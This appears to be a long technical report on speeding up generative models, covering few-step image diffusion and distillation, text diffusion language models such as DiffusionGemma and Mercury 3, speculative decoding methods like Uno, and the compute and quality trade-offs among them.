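Xu and Wang (2026), in *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach*, combined both ideas in a model called FiST. It first learns to match two or three points along a teacher's path. The second stage removes the teacher and trains all the steps together against real images, using a discriminator like a GAN's. With three steps, the model scored 5.23 after the first stage and 1.11 after the second. One step gave 1.47, and four steps did no better than three. The discriminator needed features learned with help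 from another pretrained image model. With an ordinary diffusion model's features, the score stayed above 8.

The table shows the progress on ImageNet at 256 × 256. The figure for Shortcut comes from *Scalable Beckmann Maps Improve One-step Generation* (2026).

| Method | Published | Passes per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | December 2022 | 500 | 2.27 |
| Shortcut | 2025 | 1 | 10.60 |
| MeanFlow | May 2025 | 1 | 3.43 |
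| Improved MeanFlow | December 2025 | 1 | 1.72 |
| W-Flow | May 2026 | 1 | 1.29 |
| GenFirst | August 2026 | 500 | 0.97 |
| FiST | September 2026 | 2 | 1.15 |
| Priming Models (Park and colleagues) | October 2026 | 1 | 1.19 |

DiT and GenFirst take 250 steps with two passes per step, because guidance needs a second prediction. The one-step models build guidance into training, so they also avoid the second pass. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) reports a one-pass model with a lower FID than LightningDiT and RAE, two strong multi-step models.

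### The speed-up against faster GPUs

Progressive distillation appeared 20 months after DDPM and scored slightly better on CIFAR-10 with 4 steps than DDPM had with 1,000. Its network was larger, so the compute per image fell by a factor of somewhat less than 250. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement for 2023 to 2025, GPUs would have become about 1.9 times as cost-effective in those 20 months.

The three years from DiT to Improved MeanFlow match Epoch AI's period almost exactly. GPUs improved by a factor of about 3.3, while the number of passes fell from 500 to 1 and the FID improved. At that rate, hardware alone would take about 16 years to improve 500-fold. The advantage is smaller against a multi-step model with a short schedule. RAE scored 1.13 with 100 passes, so Priming Models cut the number of passes by a factor of 100 at about the same FID, equivalent to between 11 and 12 years of hardware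 progress.

DDIM and the solvers need no extra training. Progressive distillation used 50,000 updates per halving, so its eight rounds on ImageNet at 64 × 64 took 400,000 updates, compared with 550,000 for the original model. Each distillation update also runs the teacher twice. If an ordinary update takes as much compute as three forward passes, a distillation update takes as much as five, and the eight rounds take about 1.2 times the compute of the original training. Salimans and Ho found that 10,000 updates per round still gave excellent results, which would cut the extra compute to about a quarter of that used in the original training.

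A large service soon saves more compute than distillation takes. If distilling DiT took as much compute as training it, 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP, saving about 59 trillion FLOP per image would offset that after 11 million images.

The newer methods vary more in training compute. FiST took 60,000 updates on batches of 1,024, the equivalent of 48 passes through ImageNet, but its teacher had to generate a full path for every example in the first stage. At 50 passes through the teacher per path, that would take about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, more than a third of DiT's training compute. *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026) trained its student for the equivalent of 40 passes through the data and found no gain in FID beyond four steps. Priming Models used about a tenth of the training compute of earlier one-step methods with a similar FID.

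### The remaining quality gap

FID can no longer be used to determine how much quality generators lose by using fewer steps. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that real photographs outside the reference set scored 1.68, worse than many generators. They then trained generators directly on FID, using running averages of the image statistics so that each update needed only 1,024 new images. One-pass models trained this way reached an FID of 0.72.

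They also built a broader score, which averages the distance over six image-recognition networks and is scaled so that real photographs score 1. Training on FID alone improved one model's FID from 2.59 to 0.77 but worsened its broader score from 10.73 to 12.86. Training on three of the six networks at once worked much better. The best one-pass model at 256 × 256 scored 1.89, ahead of every multi-step model in the comparison, though half the networks used to score it had also been used to train it. People still preferred the real photographs. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) later reached 1.30 on a similar scale with 14 networks, compared with about 2.05 for the best earlier generator.

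Slower models do better on a different test. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (November 2026) scores fidelity and coverage by Chamfer distance, which measures how far each image in one set lies from its nearest neighbour in the other. By this measure, DiT with 250 steps still beat newer few-step models that had lower FIDs. Improved MeanFlow was about 6% worse than DiT on fidelity and 1% worse on coverage, and the eight-step model IMM was 10% and 2% worse. Priming Models also did worse on both, although their FID was less than half of DiT's. DiT dates from 2022, so few-step models may trail the best multi-step models of 2026 by more.

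For text prompts, *ROAD* (2026) trained a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using only a GAN loss. The one-step model had a much better FID than its teacher and competing four-step models, but scored slightly below the four-step models on measures of human preference.

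## How does a diffusion model write text, and how much faster is it?

An autoregressive language model needs a full pass through its network for every token it writes. A text diffusion model starts with a draft of blank or random tokens and improves many of them in each pass, as an image diffusion model cleans up all its pixels at once. By late 2026 the fastest of these text models wrote more than 1,000 tokens a second for a single user, though usually with some loss of quality.

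### Why one token at a time leaves a GPU idle

For every pass, a GPU reads the model's parameters from its memory into its processing units. It also reads the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the earlier text so the network doesn't have to process that text again. When the GPU serves only one user, these transfers take far longer than the arithmetic, according to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026).

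Their example is Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight autoregressive model. It is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only some of the network. About 3.85 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters are active for any one token, which is 3.85 GB at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 TB a second from memory, so loading them takes about 1.1 milliseconds. Each parameter then needs one multiplication and one addition, or 7.7 billion operations in total, which take 0.004 milliseconds at the chip's peak of about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Loading takes nearly 300 times as long as calculating. In practice Gemma 4 wrote 204 tokens a second, or one every 4.9 milliseconds, because reading the cache and running the software also take time.

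Companies that serve many users get around this by batching, which means reading the parameters once to produce the next token of many answers. This raises total output but doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner. Speeding up a single answer requires producing more of its tokens in each pass. Speculative decoding produces a few extra by having a small model draft them for the large one to check, and diffusion models are designed to produce many more.

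### Noise made of words

Image diffusion adds a little random noise to the brightness of each pixel. A word can't be made slightly noisy in this way, because tokens are entries in a vocabulary, and neighbouring entries need not have similar meanings. Some early researchers turned each token into a list of numbers, added noise to the list, and rounded the result back to the nearest token. The resulting text was often poor, which Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models*, attribute to the mismatch between continuous noise and discrete tokens. Real tokens occupy a tiny part of the space of possible lists, so denoising could drift far from all of them and end on an unrelated word.

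Most current models corrupt the tokens themselves. In masked diffusion, each token becomes a blank with probability t, where t is the noise level. At t = 0.25, a 20-token sentence loses about five tokens, and at t = 1 it loses all of them. In uniform-state diffusion, a random token from the vocabulary replaces the original. The network then also has to work out which tokens are wrong, because nothing marks them.

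### The masked-diffusion loss

The network learns by filling in the blanks. Kuleshov and colleagues give the standard training objective, which as a loss is

L = average over t and z_t of (1/t) · Σ −log p(x_i | z_t)

where z_t is the text after masking at level t, and the sum covers every blank position i, whose correct token is x_i. Suppose a sentence has eight tokens, t is 0.5 and four tokens are blank. If the network gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the sum is 4.6. Dividing by t gives 9.2, or 1.15 per token of the sentence. Without the division, lightly masked sentences would count for too little because they have few blanks.

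BERT, a language model from 2018, also learned by filling in blanks, but always with about 15% of the tokens missing. The diffusion model trains with anywhere from none to all of the tokens missing, which prepares it for every stage of writing, including the start, when there is no text yet. Its loss is also an upper bound on the one that autoregressive models minimise, so researchers can compare the two families on one scale.

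### One sentence in three denoising steps

In each pass, the network predicts all positions at once, so no prediction can depend on the others. If an answer is equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles", choosing the two words separately gives "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. The sampler, the program that runs the network and builds the draft, therefore keeps only the highest-confidence predictions and leaves the other positions for later passes.

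The table shows a masked model answering the question "What does Anna do on Saturdays?" The confidences are invented. A question mark stands for a blank, and the sampler keeps any word with a confidence of at least 0.75.

| Step | Predictions and confidences | Draft after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She 0.97, sell 0.45, bread 0.40, in 0.80, the 0.95, market 0.50 | She ? ? in the ? |
| 2 | She 0.99, sells 0.97, bread 0.60, in 0.82, the 0.99, market 0.90 | She sells ? in the market |
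| 3 | She 0.99, sells 0.99, bread 0.85, at 0.78, the 0.99, market 0.95 | She sells bread at the market |

In step 1 the subject could still be "she" or "they", so the network predicts the verb with low confidence. Once "She" is in the draft, "sells" is nearly certain. In step 3 the word "market" makes "at" more likely than "in", so the sampler replaces "in" with "at". An autoregressive model would need six passes for these six words. Diffusion saves more passes on longer text. For example, DiffusionGemma wrote a 22-word sentence in seven passes.

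### Revising earlier choices

Plain masked diffusion can't make the correction in step 3, because it is never trained on examples where a filled position changes. One remedy is remasking, which turns some filled positions back into blanks so that the network can fill them again. Kuleshov and colleagues compare the methods by MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human text. Remasking scored 0.40 with 1,024 steps and 0.66 with 4,096. Plain masked diffusion scored 0.04, and an autoregressive model scored 0.76.

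In uniform-state diffusion, every position always holds some token, and the network can replace any of them in any pass, so it doesn't need remasking. DiffusionGemma works this way, and a small test shows the benefit. Google DeepMind asked it and Gemma 4 to work out 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 began with −1, worked through the sum, and had to correct itself at the end. DiffusionGemma's draft also began with −1, but changed to −15 in the next pass and then to −25, the correct answer, as the reasoning developed further down the draft.

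Masked models usually train faster and predict text better, while uniform-state models need fewer passes to write it. But in *Diffusion Language Models*, Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) tested two small models of equal size trained on the same web text, and the uniform-state one predicted text better. Its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, where lower is better) was 24.4, compared with 28.5 for the masked model. The autoregressive GPT-2 did better than both, at 21.0.

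### Writing in blocks

The basic method generates text of a fixed length, but answers vary in length. Block diffusion solves this by writing one block at a time, denoising all of a block's tokens together and freezing them before starting the next. The frozen text goes into a KV cache, so the network processes it only once. A mistake in a finished block stays there, as it does in autoregressive text.

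Writing in blocks saves a lot of compute. Bertolani and colleagues counted the operations that several models used to answer grade-school maths questions. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that refines its whole answer in every pass, used about 1,200 times as many operations as the autoregressive Qwen3-8B, because it ran about 1,000 passes over the full text. Fast-dLLM, a block model of the same size as Dream, used 1.7 times as many as Qwen3-8B. It got 83% of the questions right, compared with 78% for Dream and 87% for Qwen3-8B.

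### From early models to Mercury 3

The first diffusion models that worked directly on tokens trailed autoregressive ones by a wide margin. In 2024, simpler versions of masked diffusion closed most of the gap at small scale, though the GPT-2 comparison suggests that some remained.

LLaDA scaled the method to 8 billion parameters in early 2025. Its developers trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, and because anyone could download it, it became the usual starting point for further research. Its answers were still much weaker than those of good autoregressive models. In Bertolani and colleagues' tests, it solved 34% of short programming tasks, while the autoregressive Qwen3-8B solved 63%. Dream, which started from the parameters of an autoregressive model, solved 58%. Dream also completed 75% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 8% for Qwen3-8B. A Sudoku has no natural left-to-right order,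 so it helps to be able to fill in the squares in any order.

The California company Inception released the first commercial diffusion language model, Mercury Coder, in February 2025. Ermon reports in *Introducing Mercury, the World's First Commercial-Scale Diffusion Large Language Model* that it ran at over 1,000 tokens a second on H100s. *Text Generation by Diffusion* lists two autoregressive models for comparison, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B at 207 tokens a second and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at 59. But DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite, a small open-weight model, beat Mercury Coder on all six quality benchmarks. Inception's technical report, *Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025), followed in June.

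Mercury 2, from February 2026, could reason at length before it answered. It wrote 1,009 tokens a second on Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. Mercury 2.5 reached 1,107 in September.

Inception released Mercury 3 on 19 October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that it writes 1,068 tokens a second and is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury. On Inception's benchmarks, it beat GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are small, fast models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while running four to eight times as fast. It costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens, and Inception halved both prices for the launch (Constantin, *Inception's Mercury 3*, 2026). Mercury 3 is about as fast as the first Mercury despite being much larger, probably in part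 because of newer GPUs.

Nvidia's Nemotron Diffusion models, from 2026, have between 3 and 35 billion parameters and write in blocks of 16 tokens. Nvidia also trained them to write one token at a time. Kuleshov and colleagues say the models write two to eight times as fast as comparable autoregressive models, with similar quality.

### How DiffusionGemma works

Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma as an open-weight model on 10 June 2026. The announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), gave a headline figure of text generation up to four times as fast. The later *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* contains the most detailed public measurements of a text diffusion model, including a direct comparison with the autoregressive model it came from.

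The developers started from the trained parameters of Gemma 4 26B and continued training in two stages, which together used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's own training. In the first stage, they replaced tokens in blocks of 256 with random ones, and the network learned to recover the originals. After this stage, the model wrote well with many denoising steps, but with few steps it often repeated itself, for example by writing closing brackets endlessly.

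The second stage combined step distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It raised the average score on two hard benchmarks by 10 points and the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20. It also made the answers about half as long.

The finished model writes each block as follows:

1. Fill the block with 256 random tokens.
2. Predict all 256 tokens in one pass, using the whole draft, the cached earlier text and the network's own previous predictions.
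3. Rank the predictions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain token and 0.69 for an even choice between two.
4. Keep tokens in order, from the most certain, until their total entropy passes 0.1. Put new random tokens in the other positions.
5. Repeat from step 2. Stop when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and two passes in a row give the same text, or after 48 passes.
6. Add the finished block to the cache with one more pass, and start the next block.

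In the "New York" example, each of the two words has an entropy of 0.69, so the sampler keeps only one of them. Once "New" is in the draft, "York" is almost certain in the next pass. If every prediction is 99.9% certain and has one alternative, the sampler keeps 13 tokens at once. The sampler also sharpens the probabilities more with each pass. If the model gives a token a 90% chance against a single alternative, the sampler raises that to 94% in the first pass and would raise the same 90% to nearly 99.6% in the 48th.

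The average is about 12 passes per block, but the number varies by task. DiffusionGemma took seven passes to write a string of 20 binary digits in which each digit depended on the two before it. It took four when each digit depended only on a string in the prompt. Filling in a data form from a short text took two, because the form fixed most of the tokens in advance.

### The speed formula

The speed for one user is the number of tokens per pass divided by the time per pass:

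19.74 tokens / 0.01356 seconds = 1,456 tokens a second

A block of 256 tokens takes 13 passes, 12 to denoise it and one to update the cache. That works out to 19.7 tokens per pass, close to the measured average of 19.74. The 13.56 milliseconds is for an H100 serving one request with 4,096 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens.

On the same GPU, Gemma 4 wrote 204 tokens a second, or 303 with speculative decoding. DiffusionGemma was 7.1 times as fast as plain Gemma 4 and 4.8 times as fast as Gemma 4 with speculative decoding.

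Each pass handles 256 tokens instead of one, yet takes only about 2.8 times as long. It would take less time if Gemma 4 weren't a mixture of experts. One token uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, but the 256 tokens in a block together use about 84, so the GPU has to load many more parameters.

### The cost in quality

The table compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4. Both models reason before they answer. The middle column shows DiffusionGemma writing one token at a time, which it can still do with the same parameters.

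| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 28.1 | 33.8 | 43.0 |

DiffusionGemma is almost as accurate as Gemma 4 on easy problems. On the competition maths, it gets 31% of the problems wrong, compared with 12% for Gemma 4. The 19-point gap shrinks by about 15 points when DiffusionGemma writes one token at a time, so most of the gap comes from its faster way of writing. Part of that loss is due to shorter reasoning, since the model wrote about 30% more text in the slower mode.

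Google DeepMind attributes the loss partly to the short training and partly to the second stage's emphasis on speed. The model also occasionally gets stuck repeating a word.

A fairer test of speed is the time each model takes to reach a given quality. The next table shows each model's average score on the seven benchmarks that every model completed, and its estimated time per answer, which is the average answer length divided by the writing speed.

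| Model | Average score | Tokens per answer | Tokens per second | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | 89.3 | 7,207 | 303 | 23.8 |
| Mercury 2, high effort | 86.4 | 3,882 | 600 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 4, without reasoning | 83.9 | 1,816 | 303 | 6.0 |
| DiffusionGemma, with reasoning | 80.8 | 4,001 | 1,479 | 2.7 |
| DiffusionGemma, without reasoning | 72.6 | 829 | 1,512 | 0.5 |
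| LLaDA 2.1 Flash | 59.7 | 4,371 | 375 | 11.7 |
| Nemotron Diffusion 14B | 55.0 | 941 | 49 | 19.2 |

DiffusionGemma's closest match in quality is Gemma 4 with reasoning switched off. Gemma 4 scored three points higher in that mode and took about 2.2 times as long, so the speedup at similar quality is closer to twofold than fivefold. That is still a large gain for a voice assistant or a program that calls a model hundreds of times in a row, but someone who wants the best answer would choose Gemma 4 with reasoning and wait 24 seconds.

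The speeds of LLaDA and Mercury 2 aren't directly comparable with DiffusionGemma's. LLaDA 2.1 Flash, which has 100 billion parameters, ran on eight newer GPUs. Google DeepMind timed Mercury 2 through its public service, where it was slower than the 1,009 tokens a second Inception measured. Nemotron Diffusion ran on a single H100, as DiffusionGemma did, but used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Using 8-bit numbers typically makes a model about 1.5 times as fast. In its pure diffusion mode, Nemotron Diffusion produced only 1.8 tokens per pass, a much smaller gain than Nvidia found.

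### Why the advantage ends at about 32 users

DiffusionGemma does about 13 times as much arithmetic per token as Gemma 4, because it processes every position in a block about 13 times, while Gemma 4 processes each token of its answer once. With one user this hardly matters, because at the H100's peak speed the arithmetic for 256 tokens would take only about one millisecond of the 13.56.

With 32 simultaneous users, each DiffusionGemma pass covers 8,192 tokens, and the arithmetic alone would take at least 32 milliseconds. A Gemma 4 pass covers 32 tokens and needs about 0.1 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the GPU has spare capacity and each extra user adds output with little extra time per pass. In Google DeepMind's test, DiffusionGemma produced more text in total than Gemma 4 with speculative decoding up to about 32 simultaneous requests, and less beyond that.

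The break-even point could move in diffusion's favour. Google DeepMind had not yet tuned its software for large batches, and it expects a way of choosing tokens that takes less compute to raise the output considerably. Diffusion should also do better in conversations with a long history, because the GPU reads the cache about 20 times less often for the same amount of text.

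## What does text diffusion cost to train, and have rivals matched its speed?

A diffusion language model generates text quickly, but training one from scratch takes more compute than training an autoregressive model to the same loss. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it takes about 16 times as much. Newer estimates are lower, and most developers avoid much of this compute by converting a trained autoregressive model. Diffusion's speed advantage has shrunk because autoregressive models can now produce several tokens per pass, and some run on chips that suit them better than GPUs do.

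### Where the 16-fold figure came from

Nie and colleagues trained autoregressive and masked diffusion models on SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens, using nearly identical transformers. The main difference was that the autoregressive model predicted each token from only the earlier ones, while the masked diffusion model predicted blanked-out tokens from the rest of the text.

Nie and colleagues compared the two methods at equal compute, using the rule that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. A budget of 10^20 FLOP can train a model with 200 million parameters on about 83 billion tokens, but one with a billion parameters on only about 17 billion. A model that is too small can't learn much from its text, and one that is too large doesn't get enough text. A badly chosen size could make either method look worse than it was, so they trained several sizes at each budget,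 fitted a curve to the losses and took the curve's lowest point.

The training budgets ran from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. Over that range the two models' losses fell at nearly the same rate, so the masked model consistently needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. With a scaling exponent of 0.062, its loss was about 19% higher at equal compute.

A masked model with 1.1 billion parameters beat TinyLlama, an autoregressive model with the same size and training compute, on four of eight tests of language understanding. On a test of open-ended answers, though, the masked model needed 16 times the pretraining to match an autoregressive model of its size, and it then generated text 1.4 times as fast. Few developers would do that much extra pretraining for that gain in speed, although the masked model ran without any of the usual software optimisations.

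### How much of the gap was real

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in October 2026 with about 1,700 models, which took about 136,000 Nvidia B200 GPU-hours to train. They kept the same text and most of the training recipe but counted compute more exactly. The six-FLOP rule leaves out attention, which accounts for 17% of training compute in their smallest autoregressive model and 29% in the masked model of the same size.

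Their largest correction was to the scoring. A masked model can fill in a text in any order, and the usual score averages over random orders. In practice, the sampler fills in the most confident position first. Suppose the text is "the cat", and the model gives these probabilities:

- "the" first, with probability 0.5, then "cat" with 0.02, which makes 0.01 for the pair
- "cat" first, with probability 0.005, then "the" with 0.6, which makes 0.003 for the pair

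A perfect model would have the same total loss in either order, but real networks don't. The average loss over both orders is 2.6 per token. The sampler would start with "the", where the model is more confident, and the loss for that order is 2.3. The usual score is therefore higher because it includes an order the sampler never uses.

Scoring the same models in the order they actually use cut the compute multiple from 17.8 to 12.8, so a little over a quarter of the original figure came from the scoring method. The remaining 12.8 was a real difference in training efficiency, which better designs partly closed.

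| Design | One network | Encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text at once, usual score | 17.8 | |
| Whole text at once, exact score | 12.8 | |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, exact score | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 16 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Blocks of 8 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Block diffusion normally processes each training text twice, once clean, as context for later blocks, and once with noise, for the model to restore. Each training step takes about twice the compute, so the same total compute allows only about half as many steps. The model still learned more, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that some left-to-right order helps a model learn language. Most of this gain didn't show in the usual score, which put the multiple for blocks of 32 at 16.5, hardly below 17.8.

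The encoder-decoder design avoids much of the double work. The encoder layers process only the clean text, and the decoder layers use the encoder's output as context to restore the noisy blocks. The best share of layers for the decoder ranged from 64% to 77% and rose with block size.

The models with lower loss also did better on eight standard benchmarks, so the revised multiples probably reflect ability as well as loss. But Wang and colleagues used a single random seed and one set of learning rates, and leading models train on more than 10,000 times their largest budget. They also revised the figure only for masked diffusion. They list estimates of 20 times for models that add noise to continuous numbers and 23 times for uniform-state diffusion, which DiffusionGemma uses. Better scoring might lower those too.

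The comparison also assumes that new text is plentiful. In two studies that Wang and colleagues cite, masked models eventually outperformed autoregressive ones when both were trained on repeated passes through a limited collection of text.

### Why small blocks give up speed

*One Call Ahead* (2026) notes that using blocks of one token is the same as autoregressive writing, so the multiple should approach 1 as blocks shrink. Part of the drop to 3.0 therefore comes from making the model more autoregressive. A block of four can't yield more than four tokens per pass, while DiffusionGemma gets nearly 20 per pass from its blocks of 256. Apart from the whole text, Wang and colleagues tested no blocks larger than 32 tokens, and the multiple for blocks of 256 is probably above 7.8.

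*Set Diffusion* (Arriola and Kuleshov, 2026) describes the same trade-off for models that can fill in tokens anywhere in the text. A stronger left-to-right order lowers the loss and improves the writing, while a freer order lets the model fill in more tokens at once.

The best block size also depends on how many users the GPU serves at once. An H100 can do about 300 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and running a model takes roughly one operation per byte for each token in the pass. With 32 users, blocks of 8 put 256 tokens in each pass, which nearly fills the GPU's computing capacity. With one user, a block of 8 uses less than 3% of it.

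### Starting from a finished autoregressive model

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifusion* that training a diffusion model from random parameters discards what existing autoregressive models have already learned. DiffuGPT, DiffuLLaMA and Dream instead started from the parameters of GPT-2, LLaMA and Qwen.

The conversion works because an autoregressive network already predicts the next token at each position, so shifting its outputs by one position gives a usable first guess at the clean text. Jiang and colleagues start with these shifted outputs and gradually let each position see later tokens as well as earlier ones. In their tests on GPT-2, converting directly to uniform-state diffusion worked about as well as converting to masked diffusion first.

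Converting Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma took less than 10% as many tokens as training Gemma 4. Even if each conversion token took twice the usual compute, training and conversion together would take at most 1.2 times the compute of training alone. Nvidia trained its 14-billion-parameter Nemotron Diffusion autoregressively on a trillion tokens and then as a diffusion model on 300 billion more.

These totals are far below 7.8 or 12.8 times, but those multiples compare models with equal loss, and DiffusionGemma scores lower than Gemma 4. A converted model also starts from a trained autoregressive model, so diffusion hasn't replaced autoregressive pretraining.

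### Speculative decoding

Autoregressive models can also write more than one token per pass. A large model can check many proposed tokens at once, because the whole text is already there, and speculative decoding makes use of this:

1. A small draft model proposes several tokens, each with a probability q.
2. The large model reads them all in one pass and gives each its own probability p.
3. From left to right, the program accepts each token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q.
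4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives more probability than the draft model did. If it accepts everything, the large model adds one more token.

Suppose the next word could be "bread", "fruit" or "cakes". The draft model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the large model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The program accepts a drafted "bread" five times in six and a drafted "fruit" three times in four, so it rejects a fifth of all drafts. It replaces every rejected word with "cakes", the only word more probable under the large model. The three words then appear as often as they would if the large model chose them itself. The method is lossless, meaning it changes the speed but not the distribution of the answers.

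If the program accepts each token with probability a, a draft of k tokens yields on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens per check. At a = 0.8, that is 3.4 tokens for a draft of four and 4.3 for a draft of eight. The drafting takes time as well. If each draft token takes a tenth as long as a pass through the large model, both lengths give a speed-up of 2.4 times, so the longer draft gains nothing.

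In practice the acceptance rate *a* also falls for later tokens in the draft. An autoregressive draft model builds on its own unchecked tokens, so an early mistake spoils the later ones. *DEER* (2025) tackles this problem by drafting with a diffusion model, which also proposes the whole draft at once. In the example above, drafting all eight tokens in a single pass would raise the speed-up from 2.4 to 3.9. *DART* (2026) uses a similar one-pass design.

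The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* puts the best speculative decoding methods at three to six tokens per pass. The version it tested on Gemma 4 got only 1.4, so DiffusionGemma's 4.8-fold lead is over a fairly weak form of speculative decoding. Gemma 4 may be hard to speed up this way, because each extra token in a pass also makes the GPU load more of the model's experts.

Some developers loosen the acceptance rule to gain speed, but lose some quality. According to *Speculative Diffusion is a Tale of Two Tradeoffs* (2026), a looser rule has much the same effect as running a diffusion model with fewer denoising steps.

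### Uno: diffusion as a drafting method

In September 2026, Sahoo, Chen and colleagues published a method that puts the draft model inside the large one (*Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*). Their Uno models keep an autoregressive model's parameters fixed and add a small set of diffusion weights to every layer.

To write the next few tokens, Uno appends random tokens to the text and replaces them all in one pass with the diffusion weights switched on. A second pass with those weights switched off checks the draft by the rule of speculative decoding, so the answers follow the original model's distribution exactly. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) also drafts in diffusion mode and checks in autoregressive mode, but its diffusion training changed the shared parameters, so its answers no longer follow the original model's distribution.

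Training the diffusion weights is a form of distillation, because they learn to match the autoregressive model's probabilities. The loss measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and this difference determines how often the program rejects a draft. Sahoo and colleagues trained the weights on 7 billion tokens, compared with about 23 trillion for the autoregressive model. Training the diffusion weights took about 3,800 GPU-hours. For Qwen3-8B, the added weights came to 0.35 billion parameters and took about 1,000 GPU-hours to train.

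The table gives speeds on a single H200 GPU using 16-bit numbers, with 1,024 input tokens and 8,192 output tokens. EAGLE-3 and DFlash are speculative decoding methods that use separate draft models, and DFlash's draft model is a diffusion model. The figures for plain Qwen3-8B are calculated from Uno's reported speed-ups.

| Model | Tokens a second, one request | Tokens a second in total, largest batch |
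|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, plain | about 180 | about 3,600 |
| Qwen3-8B with EAGLE-3 | 284 | 4,944 |
| Qwen3-8B with DFlash | 370 | 5,351 |
| Qwen3-8B with Uno | 445 | 5,733 |
| Uno 8B, trained from scratch | 405 | 5,255 |
| Nemotron Diffusion 14B | 290 | 2,794 |
| DiffusionGemma 26B | 836 | 1,136 |

For one request, DiffusionGemma was still twice as fast as Uno. Each of its passes took about 21 milliseconds and produced 17.6 tokens, while each of Uno's took under 7 milliseconds and produced 2.7.

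When serving many requests at once, Uno produced 4.6 times as much text in total as DiffusionGemma. At that load, the GPU's arithmetic speed limits how fast they can run. Uno uses blocks of four and processes about two positions for every token it writes, one in drafting and one in checking, while DiffusionGemma processes more than 14.

Uno's speedup over its own starting model is smaller than the "up to 3×" in the abstract. In the detailed results, it is 2.2 times for one request and 1.5 times for a batch of 64. On Qwen3-8B, the figures are 2.5 and 1.6 times.

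DiffusionGemma's 836 tokens a second is well below the 1,456 that Google DeepMind measured on an H100, an older GPU with slower memory. Google DeepMind used 8-bit numbers and software tuned for the model, so part of Uno's advantage may come from the test setup. However, Google DeepMind also found that autoregressive models pull ahead at about 32 simultaneous requests.

Sahoo and colleagues' comparison with Mercury 2 is even less fair. They report that Uno's total output is 4.6 times as high, but the Mercury 2 figure of 1,154 tokens a second comes from ten requests to a public service, while Uno ran the largest batch that fitted on the GPU. For a single request, Mercury 2 was faster, at 769 tokens a second, though it ran on newer hardware.

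Uno also scored higher than DiffusionGemma, for example 86.3 against 70.7 on the competition maths of AIME 2026 and 68.4 against 18.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Those gaps reflect both the methods and the different autoregressive models the two systems started from. Uno's method contributes by speeding up its starting model without lowering its scores.

Uno can also make an autoregressive model cheaper to train by speeding up reinforcement learning, in which the model spends most of its time writing practice answers. Sahoo and colleagues used the diffusion weights to write these answers, which made training up to 40% faster in maths and programming. The diffusion weights stayed fixed while the autoregressive parameters changed, yet the number of tokens per pass fell by only 6%.

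### Chips built for one token at a time

A different chip can remove the memory bottleneck that gives diffusion its advantage on a GPU, without any change to the model.

The American company Cerebras makes the WSE-3, a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 GB of memory on the chip itself. According to Cerebras, the WSE-3 reads that memory at 21 petabytes a second, about 6,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its own. In October 2024, Cerebras reported running Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an autoregressive model, at 2,100 tokens a second using speculative decoding. Mercury Coder reached half that speed four months later. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that runs on Cerebras hardware at more than 1,000 tokens a second.

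Comparing these speeds with those of a single GPU would be unfair. A WSE-3 has about 57 times the silicon area of an H100, and Llama 3.1 70B needs four WSE-3s at 16 bits per parameter. Chips from Groq, another maker of such hardware, have only 230 MB of memory each, so the same model would need at least 300 of them even at 8 bits. Diffusion reaches similar speeds on one ordinary GPU, although with much smaller models.

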